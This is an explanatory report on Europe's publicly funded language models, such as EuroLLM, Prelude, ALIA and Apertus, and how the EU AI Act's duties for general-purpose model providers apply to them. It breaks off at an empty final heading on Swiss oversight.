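# Europe's public language models and the EU's capacity to evaluate them

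## Europe's public language models and the bodies that oversee them

European governments, universities and the European Commission pay for language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These include Spain's ALIA and Switzerland's Apertus. The Latvian company Tilde trained its TildeOpen model on a public supercomputer, and two EU-funded consortia, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, aim to cover every official EU language. Anyone can download almost all of these models for free.

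The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess them for large-scale harm, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Today's public models appear to fall below the threshold for this duty, but their backers want much bigger ones. If a publicly funded European model crossed the threshold, its developer, which may be a university or a consortium of twenty partners, would have the first duty to test it. An office of the European Commission would check the developer's work, and the Commission helps pay for some of these models.

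### How a language model is made

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit a huge collection of text. The numbers of parameters and training tokens together give a fair idea of a model's scale. EuroLLM-22B has 22.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026).

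This produces a base model, which only continues text. A second round of training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. For ALIA, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) used about 714,000 sample conversations and then some 70,000 pairs of better and worse answers, roughly a quarter of them about safety. Those figures come from *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, the model card from BSC's language technology group (BSC-LT). A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon generally learned to do so in this second round.

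A model's parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights when anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that developers of open-weight models do not release the training data and often reveal little about it beyond the number of tokens. Their own model, Apertus, is "fully open", meaning that they published the weights together with the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data, and intermediate versions saved during training. With these, an outside tester can do far more than with the weights alone, such as trace when in training a given ability appeared.

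### The models in December 2026

| Model | Builder | Main public support | Parameters | Languages | Release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Consortium of universities and companies | EU research funds; EuroHPC supercomputer | 9.2 billion | 35 | Improved version February 2026 | Base and assistant versions available |
| EuroLLM-22B | Same consortium | Same | 22.6 billion | 35 | 14 December 2025 | The project's flagship |
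| OpenEuroLLM reference models | Consortium of 20 partners | EU's Digital Europe Programme | 2 billion | Various | By March 2026 | Research tools |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | Same | 9.1 billion | 35 or 36 | 2 December 2026 | Base model only; assistant version due within weeks |
| ALIA-40B | BSC | Spanish government | 40.4 billion | 35 | 21 January 2025 | Assistant version 2606, "as-is", for research and development |
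| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss public institutions | 8 and 70 billion | 1,811 in training data | 2 September 2025 | Followed by Apertus 1.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Same | Same | 8 and 70 billion | Builds on Apertus | 24 July 2026 | Current version; adds images and audio |
| TildeOpen 30B | Tilde (Latvia) | EuroHPC supercomputer | 30 billion | 34 | Paper March 2026 | Open weights |
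| EU Institutional LLM | European Commission's translation department | European Commission | Built on Mixtral 8x7B | 24 | 16 July 2026 | In use at the Commission |

EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run shared supercomputers. The EuroLLM project trained its models on one of them, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, with further support from the EU's Horizon Europe programme and the European Research Council. EuroLLM (2025) announced the 22B model in December 2025. BSC, which runs MareNostrum 5, also trained ALIA on it. Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, another EuroHPC supercomputer.

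OpenEuroLLM has taken longer to produce a model. After its first year it had only small reference models, which the partners trained to compare languages and data mixes. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the consortium planned an 8-billion-parameter model for the summer, and its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said computing power for the final models remained a significant problem. The model did not come out that summer. Prelude 9B, which seems to be a slightly larger version of it, came out on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026).

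The partners trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 graphics processors on Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. They warn in OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, that the model has had no safety training, will not refuse any request and should not be used as a chatbot in its present form. They have not yet published the data for the last phase of training. A model with 32 billion parameters has just started training, according to the project's model page, also titled *Prelude 9B*.

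Apertus is the largest of the group and has moved furthest into everyday use. Swisscom (2025) announced the first version of Apertus under a licence that permits commercial use, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) announced version 1.5. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to run a translation service for sensitive government documents, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts (EPFL, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

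The table lists the Commission itself as a builder. Its translation department further trained Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, on professionally translated EU documents. Slator (2026), a news outlet for the translation industry, reports that the resulting model already powers the Commission's document-summary service and that only legal entities based in the EU may access it.

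The list is incomplete. In their paper on TildeOpen, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues at Tilde mention two other multilingual European models, Teuken and Salamandra.

### Why governments pay for them

Language is one reason given for all of these projects. Most text on the web is in English, and a model learns little of a language that is rare in its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing models represent only partially or poorly. It also cites an earlier finding that mainstream models such as Meta's Llama 3 made a linguistic error in about one word in six when writing freely. A sentence in a smaller language may also take several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, so each answer needs more computing and less text fits into the model's context window.

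Language models built in Europe are not necessarily trained on much text in European languages other than English. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, roughly half of EuroLLM's training data is in English, 27% is in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese combined, and 9% is in all other European languages combined. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of Prelude's data.

Tilde took a different approach with TildeOpen. Its team repeated texts in small languages up to two and a half times. It gave every language an equal share of the data at the start and end of training, and used a more natural distribution in between. TildeOpen scored 99.0% on a grammar test, against 95.7% for Gemma 2, a Google model of similar size. On translated exam-style knowledge questions, however, TildeOpen scored 59.9% and Gemma 2 scored 69.3%. A model's knowledge and abilities matter more than its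 grammar for the risk of large-scale harm.

Governments also want independence from foreign suppliers. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*, which announces EuroLLM-22B, warns against relying on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose models may have limited openness and uncertain availability. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, launched ALIA as a technological sovereignty project. ALIA is entirely publicly funded, according to BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025). The document also says that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, verifies the models, but the document does not describe the checks.

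European teams still learn a good deal from the foreign companies they want to be independent of. Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and TildeOpen follows that of Llama 3. BSC generated many of ALIA's sample conversations with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Governments worry most about a foreign company being able to switch off a model they depend on, and none of this makes that possible with the European models.

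Openness also lets public bodies find out what they are building on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus only on openly available data and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where the opt-out came after the crawl. They made these choices partly with the AI Act's data rules in mind.

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the leaders of the Swiss project Apertus, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A public model that needed tests for large-scale harm would therefore be a departure, but it may not be far off, since in July 2026 the Commission selected a consortium called EUROPA to develop another open model for all 24 official languages.

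### What the AI Act regulates

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. *Article 3*, which the European Commission reproduces online, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Apertus is a general-purpose model, and Ticino's translation service is an AI system. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

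The duties for models fall on the provider, meaning the person or body, including a public authority, that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt. Under *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties apply once the provider places the model on the market. BSC's description of ALIA as part of "an experimental scientific project" therefore does not by itself make ALIA exempt.

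Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Legally, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale to the products that others build on the model. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

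Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers added a threshold that is easier to check. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were then developing such models. Training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about two thirds of the threshold, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

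The 10^25 threshold can stop matching the definition, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A public model could therefore cross the threshold and fall under the presumption even if it were well behind the leading companies' models.

### The supervisors and the dates

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission set up the office in a January 2024 decision that gave it the task of developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what such models can do, in particular very large ones with systemic risk.

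France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, according to Indiplomacy. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital-platform unit PEReN and the measurement laboratory LNE. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, leads it with the Directorate General for Enterprise. LNE (2025) lists evaluating AI among INESIA's missions.

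The duties of providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and these remain its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

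ALIA-40B first appeared before both dates. EuroLLM-22B, the first Apertus and Apertus 1.5 came out in the year between them, with Apertus 1.5 released nine days before enforcement began. Only Prelude came out after enforcement had begun. Lawmakers have since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not change the two dates for general-purpose models.

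Where dialogue is not enough, the AI Office can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. This last power is less effective for models with open weights, because copies already downloaded will keep working after the provider takes the files off its own page.

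## Who is the legal provider when a university or consortium builds a model

The AI Act puts every duty for a general-purpose model on one party, the provider. Deployers, importers and distributors have duties only under the Act's rules for AI systems, as the European Commission points out in its online answers about the Act. A project with twenty partners therefore needs to know which of them is the provider. If the partners get this wrong, the duties do not pass to the funder, the supercomputing centre or the website that hosts the files.

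Tilde is clearly the provider of TildeOpen, because it trained the model and published it under its own name, while EuroHPC only supplied the computing time. The provider is harder to identify in a university or consortium project, where one body may fund the work, several others may train the model, and the name on the download page may belong to none of them.

### When a free download counts

Whoever builds or commissions a model becomes its provider only by placing it on the EU market. Under the legal definitions that the European Commission reproduces, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.

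Universities usually release a model by uploading its weights to a public repository such as Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the first upload to such a repository as an example of placing a model on the market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository.

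A university that gives away weights as part of a research project, with no product and no customers, could argue that this is not "commercial activity". The Commission does not address this argument in its examples, and in its online answers it says only that an open-source release "can" count. The argument looks weaker for the big European projects than for a lone research group, because companies belong to both the EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM consortia. OpenEuroLLM also describes its infrastructure as a way to make AI products easier to develop in Europe.

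The model also has to be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, EuroLLM-22B and Prelude 9B each took a little over 5 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM's 2-billion-parameter research models, trained on up to 4 trillion tokens, took at most about half of 10^23 FLOP, so they probably don't count as general-purpose.

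### Who answers for each project

The guidelines cover a consortium that has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, and the Commission wants to judge each case separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the outcome depends on the facts and on the partners' contracts. It is practical to look to the coordinator first because many research consortia exist only as a contract between their members, and the AI Office needs someone who can answer a letter, hand over a model or pay a fine.

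This makes Charles University, which coordinates the 20 partners, the best guess for OpenEuroLLM. However, a company, AMD Silo AI, co-leads the project, and Prelude came out under the project's name rather than the university's. The Act defines a provider partly by whose "own name or trademark" the model carries. If the partners' agreement gives one of them the rights to the OpenEuroLLM name, or puts one in charge of releases, the AI Office could decide that this partner is the provider.

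EuroLLM's provider is harder to identify. The same rule points to the project's coordinator, but universities and companies share the work, and the models again carry the project's name. The University of Edinburgh announced the 22B version, but announcing a model does not make a member its provider. The consortium agreement and control of the account from which people download the model matter more.

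ALIA raises a different question, which is whether the client or the contractor is the provider. BSC trained the model and BSC's language technology group publishes it, while the Spanish government paid for it and launched it as a national project. Under the guidelines, a body that has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market itself is the provider. The Commission adds in its online answers that the question is "under whose authority" the training takes place, and that contracts can be evidence of this.

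BSC seems more likely than the government to be the provider, since it both trains and publishes the models. If their agreement showed that the government had commissioned BSC to build the models, and if the releases counted as the government's own, a ministry would be responsible instead. The Act allows this, because a public authority can be a provider. Paying for a model does not by itself make an organisation the provider, or the European Commission would be the provider of OpenEuroLLM's models.

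### Research models

The Act protects research through two separate rules, and publishing a model affects them differently. Article 2(6) exempts a model entirely from the Act if its makers develop it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work until the model reaches the market. According to Recital 25, lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

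The exemption for work before release ends when the model is uploaded, at least where the upload counts as placing it on the market. Until 2 December 2026, for instance, OpenEuroLLM's partners could train and test Prelude without publishing a summary of its training data. Providers have less freedom with a model on course for the systemic-risk threshold, because they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that training will cross it.

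The exclusion for purely scientific models could in principle still apply after a model is published, since a research group might publish it only so that others can repeat its experiments. The Commission appears to have some sympathy for this. It set the 10^23 threshold higher than it had first proposed, and explains in a footnote to the guidelines that the smaller models among its original examples were trained only for research, by academic groups and research non-profits, and were not typical of what the Act should cover.

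"Sole purpose" is a strict test, though. BSC can point out that it offers ALIA's assistant version for research and development and describes the project as experimental science, but the Spanish government launched ALIA as a technological sovereignty project, which weakens BSC's case. Once ministries or companies use a model for everyday work, it is hard to see how research could be its only purpose.

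A licence that restricts users to research would support a developer's claim that its model exists only for science, but the Commission treats that restriction as a reason to refuse the open-source exemption. A developer that wants European industry to use its model will have to rely on the open-source exemption, because a licence that permits any use secures that exemption but undermines the claim to be purely scientific.

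### The open-source exemption

To qualify, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission expects that information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms, and may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. It cannot forbid commercial use or require companies with very many users to get a separate licence.

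The provider must not make money from access either, which matters to public projects under pressure to recover some of their costs. A consortium may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model. It loses the exemption if it gives the model to academics but charges companies, or if people can reach the model only through the consortium's own website and the site charges them or shows paid advertising. It also loses the exemption if it asks users for personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security.

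A provider that meets the conditions is exempt from three duties. It need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if it is outside the EU like the Swiss provider, appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two duties remain. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs, and it must publish a summary of the training content. The Act keeps these two duties for open models because, as the Commission explains in its guidelines, a developer can publish all of a model's weights and still reveal very little about the data.

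The Act requires Prelude's partners to publish a summary of the data they used in training, including in the last phase. They have so far withheld the data from that phase, and the Act does not require them to release it.

The exemption does not apply to open models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that openness already provides transparency, which would make much of the paperwork redundant. But publishing a model's weights does not show whether the model can help someone carry out a biological attack, and a published model cannot be taken back. The provider of an open model above the threshold must therefore produce the full documentation and meet the extra safety duties.

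### When changing a model makes someone a provider

Public models exist partly so that others can adapt them. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible for an adapted model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

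Training EuroLLM-22B took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP (six operations × 22.6 billion parameters × 4 trillion tokens). The limit for a modifier is a third of that, 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is equivalent to training the model on about 1.3 trillion more tokens. A hospital group that trained it on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit, and would not become a provider. The same test applies to the Commission's translation department, which built its model by further training Mixtral.

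If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. For someone adapting EuroLLM-22B, this fallback would be less than a fifth of the real limit. Because the consortium published the numbers of parameters and tokens, its users can estimate the compute and apply the higher limit.

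A modifier that becomes a legal provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

Compute is a poor measure of some changes that matter for safety. Brief further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls its one-third threshold indicative, so the AI Office could still treat such a change as significant, though few modifiers would expect it to.

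### Which deadline applies to which model

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of later models must comply from the day of release. The amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk systems did not change the 2027 date, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists.

| Model | First public release | Provider must comply |
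|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | December 2024 | By 2 August 2027 |
| ALIA-40B | 21 January 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Apertus | 2 September 2025 | Since release |
| TildeOpen 30B | September 2025 | Since release |
| EuroLLM-22B | 14 December 2025 | Since release |
| Apertus 1.5 | 24 July 2026 | Since release |
| Prelude 9B | 2 December 2026 | Since release |

The table assumes that each release was a placing on the market, but new versions complicate the deadlines. The Commission counts everything that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model, whatever the provider calls the result. ALIA's current assistant version therefore probably keeps the 2027 deadline, although it came out well after August 2025. The improved EuroLLM-9B of February 2026 probably does too, if it came from the original pre-training run. If the team trained it from scratch instead, it is a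 new model and the duties already apply. The Commission concedes that distinguishing the two cases may require technical details that developers do not publish.

ALIA-40B's provider has until 2027 to do what EuroLLM-22B's had to do in 2025, even though ALIA-40B has nearly twice as many parameters. Providers of the older models also do not have to retrain a model where that is impossible, or recover information about old training data where the burden would be disproportionate, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

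WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, advises providers to work out which of their models already fall under the rules and to record their reasons. A university with several versions of a model online would benefit from doing this.

### After the grant ends

A provider's duties have no fixed end date, so they can outlast the research grant that funded the model. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing through its availability on the market and its use. People can keep using an open-weight model for years after the team that built it has disbanded.

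For an open model without systemic risk, the remaining work is little more than keeping the copyright policy and training summary up to date and handling complaints from rights holders. A university can manage this with its existing staff, provided it assigns the job before the project's researchers leave. Treating the coordinator as the provider helps because Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, should outlast the project.

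A model with systemic risk would be a much bigger commitment, because its provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Providers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). University AI teams depend heavily on fixed-term researchers, but a coordinator would need permanent posts, and a grant that ends when the model is delivered would not pay for them.

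A coordinator also risks being fined. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a university with an income below €500 million it is €15 million. The AI Office prefers dialogue, and a fine that large for a late training summary seems very unlikely. Still, a university that answers for twenty partners has good reason to use the consortium agreement to make them share any fine. The guidelines cover only the AI Act. If a model caused damage and the victims sued, the question of who had to pay would be settled under other laws.

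### Whether the duties deter public research

While the AI Act was still a draft, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that rules for models could stifle collaborative research. It asked lawmakers to cover only sufficiently capable and versatile models, and complained that the draft also covered narrow ones, such as weather models. Stability AI had a commercial interest in light rules for open models, but its argument applies at least as well to universities, which have fewer lawyers.

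Most of that complaint now has an answer. Purely scientific models are exempt, and the Commission lists weather models among its examples of what falls outside the rules. Providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold have two main duties, and hardly anyone who adapts a model becomes a provider. The Commission has also promised "particular consideration" to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which would include the public developers. EuroLLM-22B, TildeOpen and Prelude were all released after the duties took effect, so the duties did not stop them, but nobody can count how many other projects, if any, were deterred.

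Even with the exemptions, whether a free upload is commercial, whether a model serves only science and whether the coordinator is the provider all depend on the individual case. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A consortium can deal with much of this uncertainty with little effort by naming the provider in its agreement and by consulting the AI Office before it releases anything, which the Office has invited providers to do.

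The case against the duties is stronger for the larger models that governments now want. A public developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold loses the open-source exemption just as its safety costs rise, and the Act has no separate exemption for models built with public money.

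## How EU law reaches Apertus, a Swiss public model

Swiss public institutions built Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the AI Act applies to the model because its developers offer it in the EU.

### Who made Apertus and why the Act applies

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, lead Apertus, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs Alps, the computer they used to build it. The launch of Alps prompted the decision to build a model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The centre contributed more than 10 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Money came from the ETH Board, which oversees both universities, and from partners, chiefly the telecoms company Swisscom.

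The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*), and wherever the model was trained. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that even the duty to have a copyright policy applies to training done under another country's law. Apertus's developers therefore have to respect the opt-outs that EU law gives rights holders, whatever Swiss copyright law allows.

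The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, lists 14 July 2026 as the date the model was placed on the EU market. The Apertus team therefore does not seem to rely on the argument that a free release by a university is not commercial. If the team had offered Apertus only to Swisscom's customers in Switzerland, the Act would probably not have applied.

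The provider's identity is less clear. The summary names the Swiss National AI Institute. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* describes the institute as a non-profit research institute. EPFL describes the model as joint work with ETH Zurich and their partners within the Swiss AI Initiative. If the institute is a shared name and not a separate legal entity, the AI Office would have to write to EPFL, ETH Zurich or both.

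### The authorised representative

Before placing a model on the EU market, a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative inside it by written mandate (*Article 54*). This gives the AI Office a contact in its own jurisdiction. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, gives the Office the information it needs and cooperates with it. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the agreement and tell the Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

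Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the models pose systemic risk. Apertus seems to qualify for this exemption, since anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The developers also have a separate acceptable use policy, which could put the exemption at risk if it banned much more than dangerous uses. They left the template's instruction in the field for the representative's details, which says that the field applies only to providers outside the EU. Since they are outside the EU, it would have been clearer to write that they were relying on the exemption.

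The exemption would end if Apertus were classed as having systemic risk. A model can be classed this way by crossing the compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Training Apertus took nearly seven times as much compute.

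Designation for systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities, though, and Apertus is well behind the leading models. In the developers' tests, the first 70-billion-parameter version averaged 55.2 on reasoning, while Meta's Llama 3.3, an older model of the same size, averaged 80.8. A larger successor is much more likely to be classed as having systemic risk than the current model.

The Swiss universities would then need a representative, full documentation and the extra safety work before releasing that successor in the EU. They might have to pay well for a representative. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, warns that authorities can fine representatives themselves. Their liability is less certain for general-purpose models than for AI systems, because the Act's separate article on fines for models mentions only providers. Friedl also notes that failing to appoint a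 representative can lead to restrictions on the model.

### What the developers have published

The Apertus team has published a summary of training content for each version, using the Commission's July 2025 template. The summary for Apertus 1.5, last updated on 17 July 2026, gives a total of 17 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, plus images and audio. It names the main datasets and their licences, and links to a full list. The developers state that they bought no licensed data, obtained no private datasets and did not train on users' conversations. They have promised to publish the code used to prepare the text data for 1.5.

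This is a lot of detail, but there are gaps. The developers ticked "yes" when asked whether they had used crawlers and whether they had created synthetic data. They did not name the crawlers or the sites visited, or say which AI model generated the synthetic data.

The developers say they excluded all "share-alike" data, whose licences require users to release derived works on the same terms. Yet they list a speech dataset, The People's Speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence. They may have used only the part that isn't share-alike, as they say they did with a legal and a medical collection, but they do not say so for this dataset.

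Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to copy. To apply these opt-outs, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026, *Apertus*) took the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text and looked up each one's robots.txt as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they deleted its pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. Where they could not find a file, they treated the site as having given permission.

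The team used the same January 2025 list for Apertus 1.5, whose training data runs to April 2026. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 would not be on that list. The developers say they respect standard opt-outs by all websites, so the crawlers may have skipped the newspaper's later articles. Articles collected before it opted out could still be in the data.

In the summary, the developers also claim more than their research supports about preventing Apertus from repeating its training text. During training, they excluded about one token in fifty as a prediction target to stop the model learning long passages word for word. They write that this "disables" verbatim memorisation of anything longer than 50 tokens. In their 2025 technical report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method worked well for most of the books they tested, even after the model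 had seen a passage 128 times. It worked less well for texts with many slightly different copies on the web. The model closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Those works are out of copyright, but the same weakness could affect popular song lyrics, which are also widely copied online.

The third document is a file called the Apertus EU Code of Practice. The developers say in the summary that they have not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, though the file's name could suggest otherwise. They cite the file as a place to find a summary of their copyright policy. Their link leads to the version written for the first Apertus, which handled only text, although Apertus 1.5 also accepts images and audio.

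### Designed for compliance

The developers say in their papers that they designed their data filters to comply with the AI Act's data provisions. EPFL says the team gave "due consideration" to the Act's transparency duties. swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model* reports that, according to the developers, Apertus is the first major model to comply with those duties.

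That is the developers' view of their own work. The Act has no procedure for approving a general-purpose model before release, and the AI Office does not appear to have published any finding on Apertus. The Office could not yet enforce the rules when the first version came out.

The developers accepted weaker performance to meet their own standards. When they removed data with unsuitable licences from a set of sample conversations, a small Apertus model's average score across 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435, mostly because of lower scores on one family of exam-style knowledge tests.

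Some of the filters cover less than their names suggest. To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, which leaves people's names in place. In the first Apertus, the filter for toxic text covered nine of the more than 1,800 languages in the training data. Neither limit necessarily breaks the Act, which requires a copyright policy and a public summary but not perfectly clean data. The filters are also weak evidence about the risk of large-scale harm, because a model trained entirely on lawful text could still help someone attack a computer network.

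The closest thing to an outside check comes from a research group, the AI Accountability Lab. Its *Apertus* (2026) gave the first version's training summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest marks of any summary in the lab's initial research. These marks are for the document and have no legal force. The lab asked the developers to be more specific than "public text-only" data "derived mainly from web documents", and to say which EU languages the data covered. The summary for version 1.5, written more than three months later, uses nearly the same phrase and still does not list the EU languages.

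### What the AI Office could do

The AI Office would probably start with a conversation and then send a formal request for information. It could ask, for example, which crawlers the team used or which model produced the synthetic data. Ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

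The Office can also demand access to a model it wants to evaluate, but it hardly needs to with a fully open model like Apertus. It would still need people and computers to run the tests.

If the Office found a problem, it could ask the developers to meet their duties on documentation, copyright or representation. It could also ask them to reduce risks, but only after an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level (European Commission's *Article 93*). For the current Apertus, a request to correct the training summary seems far more likely.

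The same article lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The universities could take the files down from Hugging Face or ask the site to block downloads from the EU. Online services such as the Public AI Inference Utility, which offers Apertus to people outside Switzerland, could stop serving EU users. Swisscom could keep serving customers in Switzerland because the Commission's power covers only the EU market.

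As with any open-weight model, a restriction would not affect the copies people already have. The Apache licence lets them pass the model on, so someone else could put the same files back online. Researchers have also built other models from Apertus, including one for medicine, and those would remain available too. The developers could not repair the old copies either. A restriction would work better on the next version, or on EU companies unwilling to build a product on a model the Commission had objected to.

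The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently (European Commission's *Article 101*). The maximum depends partly on turnover, and it is unclear whether a university's public funding would count as turnover. Collecting the money could be difficult, because the Act gives the Commission no way to enforce a fine in Switzerland. An authorised representative would make communication easier but would not solve this problem. The Commission would depend on the universities paying voluntarily, on Swiss cooperation or on any assets the universities hold in the EU. Public universities that want European governments and companies to use their model would have a strong reason to settle any dispute long before the Commission tried to collect a fine.

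### Oversight inside Switzerland

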